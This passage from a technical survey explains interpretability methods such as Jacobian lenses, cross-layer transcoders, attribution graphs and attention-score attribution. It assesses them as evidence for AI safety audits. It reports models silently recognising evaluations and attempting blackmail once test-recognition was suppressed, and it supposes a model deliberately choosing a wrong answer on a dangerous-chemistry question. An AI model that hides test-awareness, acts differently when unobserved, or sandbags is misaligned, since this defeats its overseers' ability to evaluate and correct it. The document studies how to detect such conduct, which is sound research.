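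Compute limits coverage too. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical to read in full. To look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized a test, they sampled 50 tokens from each response. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the suspicion in its output. But on a blackmail evaluation, the NLA descriptions revealed fewer cases than the model's written reasoning. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so the sample could easily miss the relevant passage, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement about testing did not mention it.

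### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats the stream at an intermediate layer as if it were already in the form that the final layer uses. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this assumption with a measured average. For each layer $l$ they calculated

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{L}}{\partial x_t^{l}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(x_t^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(N(x_t^{l}J_l)\,W_U\big)$$

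where the average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions $t$, and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onward. The result ranks the words that an activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. A single prompt's derivatives would mix this general tendency with how the model uses the activation in that context. Averaging makes the reading less local, but it also means that the lens doesn't show how the model uses a concept on a particular prompt.

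Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a few of these word directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's stream, and most SAE features lie outside it, but it strongly affects what the model can report. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then swapped its representation for that of another item. Swapping only the part inside the J-space, which holds about 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest. The share of variance a tool explains is therefore a poor measure of how much relevant information it captures, and an SAE's error could contain something important even when it is small.

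This lens has been useful in safety tests. In a blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5. The model then said it was in a test 3% of the time, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour, although it still declined to blackmail in most runs.

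A concept's absence from the readout is much weaker evidence than its presence. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model supplied one, so it had used that information, but "adjective" appeared in the readout only when they asked it to name the part of speech. They do not claim that all strategic reasoning passes through the J-space, and a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens. Most of the evidence comes from Claude models, although *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model.

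### How the choice of layer changes the result

In the reward-model audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs two-thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers had used for their general evaluations, often described the specific habits but did not mention reward models. An auditor who kept that setting would have seen the habits but missed the reward-model bias that caused them.

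Gurnee and colleagues found similar limits for the Jacobian lens. Its readings were mostly noise in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. They were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, after which they mainly showed the next token. The researchers can't tell whether the early layers lack this kind of content or the lens fails to detect it.

Another experiment examined the layers without relying on the lens. It replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, in varying proportions. In early layers, the stream at that position reflected the mixture fairly smoothly. From about 38% of the model's depth, it was usually close to one country or the other. A tool reading at 20% depth could therefore show an ambiguity that the model has resolved by 60%.

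Layers also differ in how well people can interpret their features. In Kim and colleagues' blind ratings of image features, the middle layers scored lower than the early and late ones, partly because the middle layers contained abstract features such as the gap between two objects. A developer who chooses the layer with the clearest labels may therefore miss the evidence that matters.

A developer who claims that a concept is absent should explain how they chose the layers they examined. They should also test the tool at each layer on prompts where the concept is known to be present, so that a reviewer can judge whether an empty reading could be due to the tool not working at that layer.

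## Finding what replacement models hold fixed

Links between SAE features are hard to generalize because the MLP between them is nonlinear. A replacement model avoids this problem by replacing the MLP with a sparse, readable component, so that researchers can draw an attribution graph whose edges add up exactly. To make them add up, however, researchers treat other parts of the computation as constants, and the graph does not explain those parts.

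### From transcoder to replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The features at layer $l$ read the residual stream there:

$$f^{l} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(x^{l}W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\big)$$

JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. The sum of what all features so far write to layer $l$ is the CLT's prediction $\hat{y}^{l}$ of the MLP output $y^{l}$. Training minimizes the loss

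$$\sum_{l}\lVert \hat{y}^{l} - y^{l}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\tanh\big(c\,\lVert w_i^{l}\rVert\, f_i^{l}\big)$$

where $w_i^{l}$ is the list of all decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The first term penalizes bad predictions and the second penalizes active features. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

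The replacement model is the original model with each MLP's output replaced by the CLT's prediction. Attention and normalization run as usual. Errors can build up because each layer's features are computed from a residual stream that earlier predictions have altered. On the 18-layer model, the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to keep easy tokens from inflating the result. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

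### Making the model exact for one prompt

To explain a particular output more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalization denominators and the CLT's error at every layer and position, $e^{l} = y^{l} - \hat{y}^{l}$. The local model uses all three as constants.

| | Replacement model | Local replacement model |
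|---|---|---|
| MLP output | CLT's prediction | CLT's prediction plus recorded error |
| Attention patterns | computed | frozen |
| Normalization denominators | computed | frozen |
| Valid for | any prompt | one prompt |
| Agreement with the original | about 50% on filtered prompts | exact |

The exact agreement follows from the construction, since

$$\hat{y}^{l} + e^{l} = \hat{y}^{l} + (y^{l} - \hat{y}^{l}) = y^{l}$$

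whatever $\hat{y}^{l}$ is. A CLT with random weights would pass this test too, as would one whose features never became active. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can diverge from it elsewhere.

The attribution graph is a map of this local model. Its nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the errors and the output logits. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

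$$A_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{l=l_s}^{l_t-1} d_s^{\,l}\,J^{\,l}\,e_t$$

where $d_s^{\,l}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for layer $l$ and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J^{\,l}$ carries a vector from layer $l$ to the layer of $t$, through residual connections and the OV circuits of attention heads, with the frozen patterns as weights. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold.

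### What frozen attention leaves out

Suppose a head adds up vectors $z_j$ from earlier positions with weights $a_j$. If something upstream changes slightly, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta\Big(\sum_j a_j z_j\Big) \approx \sum_j a_j\,\Delta z_j + \sum_j (\Delta a_j)\,z_j$$

The graph keeps the first sum, which describes changes in what the head moves, and drops the second, which describes changes in where it attends.

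The dropped term can be large. In the Aunt Sally example, the head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Sally" and 0.1 on "sad". Suppose each unit of weight on "Sally" adds 1 to the evidence for the output "Sally", and weight on "sad" adds nothing. Suppose also that the attention score for "Sally" is 2.2 higher than the score for "sad" entirely because of a feature at the position of "Sally" that means "this name follows *Aunt*". Without that feature, the head would split its weight evenly and the evidence would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. In the local replacement model, removing the feature leaves the evidence at 0.9. If the OV circuit ignores the feature, the graph has no edge from it through this head.

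The graph for this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same defect, since it doesn't show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention. They also note that earlier methods could explain this kind of copying in small attention-only models, so the newer method is arguably worse for this behaviour.

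A reader can guess the missing mechanism in the Aunt Sally prompt, but it is harder to guess in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but it did not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer.

Investigating by hand, the researchers found three features that seemed active on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They suspect that the final position attends to the option these features mark. The model might instead tag "B" and "1945" as belonging together and attend directly to "B". The researchers conclude that their graphs "miss the story" where attention is critical.

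This limitation affects multiple-choice safety tests. Suppose a model recognizes the right answer to a question about dangerous chemistry and deliberately picks another option. If it makes that choice through attention, the graph could have the same shape as it would for an honest mistake, with a feature for the chosen letter leading to that letter.

Ameisen and colleagues say they focused on case studies where attention was not central, and they suspect it is central for a wide variety of other prompts. We therefore can't use their successful graphs to estimate how often the method works. Kamath and colleagues offer one remedy by extending the graphs to attention scores.

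### Error nodes

Each error node represents the part of the MLP output at one layer and position that the CLT failed to predict. It can influence later features, but it has no incoming edges, so a path traced backward stops there.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write an office macro that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and mixing up the capitals in the request. Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had activated the refusal features at the start of the reply. They do not find this surprising, because training would have done little to fit the CLT to such unusual text. But attackers often write unusual text on purpose, so a safety reviewer should expect large errors on the prompts that matter most.

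Errors also vary with depth. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. When they allowed every layer ten active features per token, the CLT failed to explain 5% to 12% of the variance of the MLP outputs in the first few layers, but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. When they instead let the CLT distribute the same total of 360 active features across layers as needed, the unexplained share in those middle layers fell by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The average over all layers, 27%, does not show this variation.

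### Replacement and completeness scores

Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. Both start by taking the absolute values of all edges and rescaling them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$, with $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ the share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$. The total influence of one node on another, over paths of any length, is then

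$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \dots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

For an output logit $t$, the replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the token embeddings $E$, and the rest starts at error nodes:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{u \in E} B_{t,u}$$

The completeness score asks how much of each node's direct input comes from embeddings and features, and averages the answer over nodes according to their influence on the output:

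$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\,g_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}, \qquad g_v = \sum_{u \in E \cup F}\hat{A}_{v,u}$$

Here $F$ is the set of feature nodes, $v$ runs over the features and the logit, and the logit has a weight of 1.

On an example graph for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with one transcoder per layer, but nearly equal completeness scores of 0.80 and 0.78. A difference in path length can produce this pattern. Suppose every node in a chain takes 80% of its input from the previous step and 20% from an error. Completeness is then 0.8 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ after two steps and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ after four. On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Much of the CLT's advantage may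 therefore come from its shorter paths, since the steps are explained about equally well in both cases.

Newer training methods have raised the scores slightly. Over 100 prompts, Zhuo and colleagues report 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness with their shared budget, compared with 0.589 and 0.897 for a CLT trained with the usual JumpReLU method. The JumpReLU CLT left 32% of the variance unexplained, the most of any type they tested, but still had the second-highest replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active features.

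Neither score measures what freezing leaves out. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph would also score 1.0 on the Aunt Sally prompt, but it would not explain why the model attended to "Sally". Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts whose next token does not appear earlier in the text, which excludes simple copying like that in the Aunt Sally prompt. The filter makes sense for comparing transcoders, but it removes an obvious group of prompts on which frozen attention is a problem.

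A reviewer should also ask whether a score describes the graph before or after pruning. For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70, while a milder setting left 236 nodes and a score of 0.87.

### Testing a graph by intervention

Since the local replacement model is built to agree with the original on the prompt, the evidence for a graph has to come from changing both models and comparing the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this by changing activations. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. Agreement got much worse over further layers, and larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction. The size of the effects deviated even more, which the researchers suspect is due to the frozen normalization denominators.

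They also switched off individual features on 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs were a fairly good guide to which features affect each other over short distances.

These tests don't capture changes in attention patterns, because the researchers held those patterns fixed in the original model as well. This is a fair way to test the edges in the graph, but it cannot show that a feature works by redirecting attention.

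Some interventions also confirm a graph almost automatically. With attention frozen, a feature's direct effect on the next one depends on the same fixed weights that the researchers used to compute the edge. If a graph has the path A → B → C → output, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, so only the later effects on C and the output really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, rather than to zero, to change the output noticeably. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

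### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps

A CLT feature in layer 1 can write directly to the MLP outputs of layer 10. This is useful when several layers build up the same feature, because the graph then has one node instead of ten. But the CLT can also use this direct connection to predict the result of a multi-step computation without representing the intermediate steps.

The loss encourages this. If a feature writes vectors of length 1 to four layers, the joined vector $w_i^{l}$ has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features that each write one such vector to one layer have lengths that add up to 4. At low activations, where tanh is nearly linear, the single feature's penalty is therefore about half as large. At high activations tanh levels off, and the extra decoder vectors add almost nothing to the penalty. In a CLT that limits only the number of active features, they add no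 penalty at all.

Researchers demonstrated the problem in a hand-built network with two MLP layers. The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each 1 or −1, and computes whether $a \ne b$ and $c \ne d$ both hold. The first layer detects the two differences and the second combines them. The CLT they trained on this network predicted both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table of input combinations and wrote the final answer directly. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered the two steps. Disabling the real network's second layer removes the answer, although in the CLT's account that layer computes nothing from the first layer's results.

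The network has only 16 possible inputs, and a lookup table may be impractical in a language model, where the evidence is less direct. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained jointly without cross-layer decoders did not show this skew. Zhuo and colleagues found a milder skew. Some early layers received more features than their difficulty would suggest, and the last layer received fewer than one per token, but most of layers 10 to 22 still had 12 to 14 per token.

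The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about the same output. Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active in 11 of 20 unrelated prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph mostly connected the output directly to features in the first two layers, as if the model had memorized the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the CLT might be right about this prompt. But the intervention is good evidence that the verb features are real and that the CLT missed them.

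Ameisen and colleagues recognize this risk. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other across layers. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) graph attributed the Copenhagen features to layer 1 and didn't show this interaction. If the features do strengthen each other across layers in the original model, the CLT misrepresents it.

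Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested a CLT on a task that earlier researchers had partly explained in terms of neurons. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small favours two-digit endings above 11, and the known neurons adjust to the starting year. Goodfire's CLT, which matched the model's next token 59% of the time, had clearly relevant features, including one that also responded to a later date in Roman numerals. But that feature promoted large numbers whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the war began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years ending in 06 to 14. A graph for 1711 alone would not have revealed this difference between the features and the neurons. The difference may come partly from how Goodfire chose the features, because it selected them on a single prompt and several narrow features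 could together do what the neurons do.

### Using neurons instead of learned features

The MLP's own neurons are an alternative to learned features. They need no extra training, and a graph that includes all of them has no reconstruction error. Ameisen and colleagues kept only neurons above an activation threshold and found that they did worse than transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs almost completely, matching SAE features. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output vector instead of its hidden activations, which made neuron circuits look about 100 times larger than necessary.

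The method also handled a harder example that Anthropic had studied with a CLT in Haiku. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 whose descriptions fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other state capitals. Changing the "state" group did not alter its top answer, so the interventions supported most, but not all, of the proposed steps.

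Analyzing neurons still involves freezing parts of the model. When Arora and colleagues calculate influence, they hold constant the attention patterns, the normalization denominators, and part of the nonlinear function in the MLP's gate. They run their final tests on the original model, where attention can respond, which gives stronger evidence that the selected neurons matter than a test on a frozen model would. This evidence still doesn't explain where the model attends.

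*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these neuron-like features account for roughly half of all feature activations. On Gemma 3 4B, they also contributed nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP in how outputs respond to small input changes. The similarity was about 0.3 for all features, about the same for the neuron-like features alone, and 0.05 for the rest. The most active neurons, adjusted by one trained linear map, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP's output less well.

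Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. They had features that were active on 75.6% of the tested two-word phrases, while neurons had almost none. The public Gemma transcoders also gave higher replacement scores than neurons at practical sizes.

The same paper reports preliminary evidence that, in two public CLTs, the more a feature relied on its cross-layer decoders, the less it resembled any neuron. This might mean that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. However, a feature that several layers really build together wouldn't resemble a single neuron either, so the correlation can't show whether the connections are unfaithful.

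A developer who presents a transcoder graph as safety evidence should therefore include a neuron graph for the same prompt. Agreement between the two would support the account of the MLPs, but both graphs would have the same gap in their account of attention.

### Signs that the crux lies in a fixed or missing part

A reader can often tell from the graph itself that something important is missing. The checks in the last column use the original model or a second tool.

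| What the graph shows | What may be missing | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A feature for an earlier token leads straight to the same token as output | why a head attended there | change the words around the earlier token and see whether the model still copies it |
| The label of an answer has a path to the output, but its content does not | how the model compared the options | keep the labels in place and swap the contents |
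| A word that ought to matter has almost no influence | the word's effect on attention | replace the word and see whether the output changes |
| Suppressing a feature has a different effect when the model recomputes attention | the feature's role in directing attention | run the intervention both ways and report both results |
| Important features receive most of their input from error nodes | concepts that the CLT failed to learn | use another tool at the same layer and position |
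| A task with several steps has a path from the first layers straight to the answer | steps that the CLT skipped | compare per-layer transcoders or neurons, and disable MLPs in the middle layers |
| Interventions have the predicted direction but the wrong size | changes in normalization | let the model recompute the denominators |
| The behaviour consists in not doing something, such as not refusing | features that stayed inactive | compare the graph with one for a similar prompt where the model does refuse |

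Interpreting the check on a word with little influence takes some judgment. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has minimal influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention. But its initial is already in the prompt, so the word may hardly matter to the completion. If replacing "National" with another word that begins with N changes the completion, the graph has missed something. If the completion stays the same, the word may have been unnecessary, or the model may have used it in a way that works with any word beginning with N.

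The last row of the table matters especially for safety, because graphs normally include only active features. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about a person, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" features stayed off. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of the two.

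## Adding attention to the instrumented part

When information moves from one token to another, a graph with frozen attention doesn't show what was moved, which head moved it, or why that head attended there. Freezing is still common. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* holds the attention patterns constant before tracing influence, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes circuit tracing as a method that replaces the MLPs and keeps the model's own attention. Several groups have now built tools for attention, which differ mainly in how many of these three things they show.

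### Reading what the heads move

The simplest tool is an SAE on the attention output. *Progress on Attention*, an informal Anthropic update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, added such SAEs to graphs built with a cross-layer transcoder. The new graphs placed each attention step at a particular layer and position, whereas the old ones summed over all routes between two features. The gain was smaller than the researchers had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from it. These features also aren't tied to fixed heads, so the same feature can come mostly from one head on one prompt and from three others on the next.

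A multi-token transcoder (MTC) predicts the attention output from the layer's input at all positions. Feature $m$ first reads each position $j$ separately, as an SAE feature would, which gives an activation $g_{j,m}$. The MTC then moves these activations with a mixture of the model's own attention patterns:

$$z_{i,m} = \sum_{j \le i}\Big(\sum_h c_{m,h}\,a^{h}_{i,j}\Big)\,g_{j,m}, \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_m z_{i,m}\,d_m$$

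Here $a^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and $d_m$ is the feature's decoder vector. The numbers $c_{m,h}$, called head loadings, are the same on every prompt, so they show which heads a feature uses. Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found that many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s.

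An MTC therefore shows what information moved and which heads moved it. But it takes the attention patterns $a^{h}_{i,j}$ from the original model, so it can't explain them any better than an SAE can.

### Expanding the attention score

To explain a pattern, Kamath and colleagues go back to the score inside the softmax, which depends on just two vectors: the stream at the position that attends (the query side) and the stream at the position it attends to (the key side). An SAE on the residual stream rewrites both. With $b$ for the decoder's bias and $\epsilon$ for the error,

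$$\bar{x}_i = \sum_u f_u d_u + b + \epsilon_i, \qquad \bar{x}_j = \sum_v g_v d_v + b + \epsilon_j$$

The score $s_{i,j} = \bar{x}_i W_{QK}\,\bar{x}_j^{\top}/\sqrt{d_h}$ is bilinear, which means that it is linear in each vector when the other stays fixed. We can therefore multiply out the two sums:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\Big[\sum_{u,v} f_u g_v\,d_u W_{QK} d_v^{\top} + \sum_v g_v\,b\,W_{QK} d_v^{\top} + \sum_u f_u\,d_u W_{QK} b^{\top} + b\,W_{QK}\,b^{\top} + r_{i,j}\Big]$$

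The remainder collects every product that involves an error:

$$r_{i,j} = \epsilon_i W_{QK}\,\bar{x}_j^{\top} + (\bar{x}_i - \epsilon_i)\,W_{QK}\,\epsilon_j^{\top}$$

This expansion is called QK attribution. The terms sum exactly to the score, and an analyst can list them by size. If the SAE reads the stream before normalization, the analyst first rescales the vectors with the recorded denominator and the learned weights $\gamma$. In models that rotate queries and keys, $W_{QK}$ also depends on the distance between the two positions.

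For a small case, take one head at the second "Aunt" in the Aunt Sally prompt, and suppose that the text also mentions a friend called Tom. Two features are active on the query side: "a name comes next" with activation 2, and "naming an aunt or uncle" with activation 1. "Sally" has the features "first name" with activation 1 and "name of an aunt or uncle" with activation 2, while "Tom" has only "first name", also with activation 1. The head's weights, including the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, give these products for one unit of each feature:

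| Query feature | × first name | × name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| a name comes next | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| naming an aunt or uncle | 0 | 0.8 |

Multiplying by the activations, and adding some invented values for the biases and errors, we get the two scores.

| Term | "Sally" | "Tom" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| naming an aunt or uncle × name of an aunt or uncle | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| a name comes next × first name | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
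| a name comes next × name of an aunt or uncle | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| naming an aunt or uncle × first name | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| query-side bias × key features | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| all terms with the key-side bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all terms with an error | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Score | 4.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

In the "Sally" column, the match between "a name comes next" and "first name" is the second largest term. But it contributes nothing to the choice between the two names, since "Tom" receives the same 1.2. The last column is a contrastive decomposition, and it is the more useful one here because the softmax depends only on differences between scores:

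$$\ln\frac{a_{i,j}}{a_{i,k}} = s_{i,j} - s_{i,k}$$

A score difference of 2.6 gives "Sally" 93% of the two names' combined attention weight. If we remove the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" from the key side, the difference falls to 0.4 and its share to 60%. The remaining 0.4 comes entirely from the error terms, so the analyst couldn't explain it. The error terms make up a larger share of the original difference (15%) than of the score for "Sally" (7%).

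Real cases have far more terms. With 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 pairs of features to list.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* explains attention without a dictionary. Its method, ACC++, looks for signals, which are the contents of low-dimensional subspaces that cause a head to attend from one token to another. It extracts a circuit from a single forward pass, without using a replacement model or copying activations between prompts. This avoids the error terms of an SAE, but signals lack the feature labels that a dictionary provides, so the analyst still has to work out what they mean.

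### Finding the heads behind an edge

An analyst also has to know which scores to expand. In a transcoder graph, an edge can connect features many layers apart, and the influence can take many routes between them. At each layer it can pass through any head or go straight on along the residual connection. With $H$ heads per layer and $L$ attention layers in between, that allows

$$(H+1)^L$$

routes. For 32 heads and five layers this is about 39 million, before we count the different token positions where a route can stop on the way. Cross-layer transcoders don't reduce this number.

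Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by reading features after every layer, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in a row. For a source feature $s$ at position $j$ and a target feature $t$ at position $i$ one layer later, head $h$ contributes

$$f_s\,f_t\;a^{h}_{i,j}\;\big(d_s\,W_{OV}^{h}\,d_t^{\top}\big)$$

A head's contribution to an edge is called its head loading on that edge. In an MTC, by contrast, head loadings belong to a feature rather than an edge and stay fixed. The analyst picks the heads with the largest loadings on an edge and expands their attention scores. For a chain of features across five layers, this means checking 160 loadings instead of 39 million routes. However, the links through the MLPs become nonlinear and may hold only for inputs near the prompt, as with any set of per-layer SAEs.

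### What QK attribution found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

On the Aunt Sally prompt, the heads that copied the name attended to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles. The second match requires the position of "Sally" to carry the information that this is an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues traced that information to another group of heads, which attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt". In these heads, features for first names on the query side match features for titles before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the key side. Together the two steps are a form of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it.

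One pair of features is rarely the full explanation, so an analyst who reports only the largest pair usually describes only part of the mechanism. When the aunt is called "Mary Sue" and the prompt ends with "Aunt Mary", the heads match "Mary" with "the token after *Mary*", and independently match aunt-or-uncle features on the query and key sides. The bias on the query side also favours names in general.

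For the multiple-choice prompt about the end of World War II, the older graph showed only that "B" led to "B". The new analysis showed that the relevant heads tend to attend to content with a "correct answer" feature, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the feature on the key side for option B and injecting it into A or C changed the model's answer accordingly. This is good evidence that the model first marks the right option and then attends to the mark.

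The "correct answer" features seemed to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so Kamath and colleagues couldn't establish how the model identified 1945 as correct. For the chemistry question that a model might deliberately get wrong, the method could show whether the model attended to an option marked as correct or to one marked in some other way, but it might not show where the marks came from.

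Another experiment asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" Two groups of attention heads contributed to the answer. Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and discordance heads attend there when they don't. A match between yellow and banana features raised the attention scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while red had the opposite effect. The concordance heads wrote a feature for plausible properties to the residual stream, which led to "Yes", and the discordance heads wrote one for discordant statements, which led to "No". There was no clear evidence of the expected method, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

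Swapping yellow for red on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No", as did scaling up the output of a single head. Changing it from "No" to "Yes" took stronger steering. The same heads appeared to check sums. With "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers five apart matched the "5", and again the researchers saw no clear sign that the model had computed 23 first.

A reviewer looking for evidence that a model represents a statement as false may find nothing with a tool that searches the residual stream for the correct value. The comparison happens in the attention score, and only its result reaches the stream.

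### One prompt is not enough to label a head

Names such as "concordance head" describe what a head did on a few prompts. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used *HeadVis*, a tool for examining heads across a wide range of text, to revisit the head in Haiku that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. It did similar work in sentiment classification and dialogues, attending to and copying content that the model had marked as relevant. They think these may all be one general behaviour, but they have no description of it precise enough to test.

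A second head had three unrelated functions. It connected the parts of long words, connected each newline to the previous one, and connected the two tokens into which the tokenizer splits a year such as 1776. For the years, QK attributions on individual examples paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the last three digits, as one would expect if the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues put each year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit. A safety claim that extends an attribution beyond the prompts analysed needs a similar test across many inputs.

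### When one behaviour uses many heads

To change Haiku's answer to the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues had to edit the key side of roughly 3% to 10% of all the model's heads. They suspect this is because of self-repair, where a head in a later layer starts attending to "Sally" if an earlier one stops. In support of this, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect when they froze the attention patterns of all the heads they weren't editing. The result also means that an intervention on a single head can fail even if the answer normally depends on that head, so a failed intervention is weak evidence that a head doesn't matter.

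The same finding fits attention superposition, the hypothesis that a model spreads one unit of behaviour over several heads and uses each head for several units. Jermyn and colleagues tested a version of this hypothesis by restricting each MTC feature to a single head. The restricted MTCs usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and their features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. They considered this moderate evidence for the hypothesis.

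An SAE trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same combined error, which suggests sharing between layers too.

Later work is more cautious. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspect attention superposition but have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They would accept as confirmation a behaviour that makes no sense in any single head but becomes clear when several heads are viewed together. Evidence that features perform worse when restricted to one head doesn't meet that standard, since heads that each make sense alone could also share a function. They also point out that a head can perform several functions without superposition, because its output has many dimensions and later layers can separate the functions using that head's output alone.

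If heads merely have several jobs, a careful analyst can study them one at a time. But if superposition is common, a coverage table with one row per head is divided into the wrong units.

### Replacing attention with Lorsa

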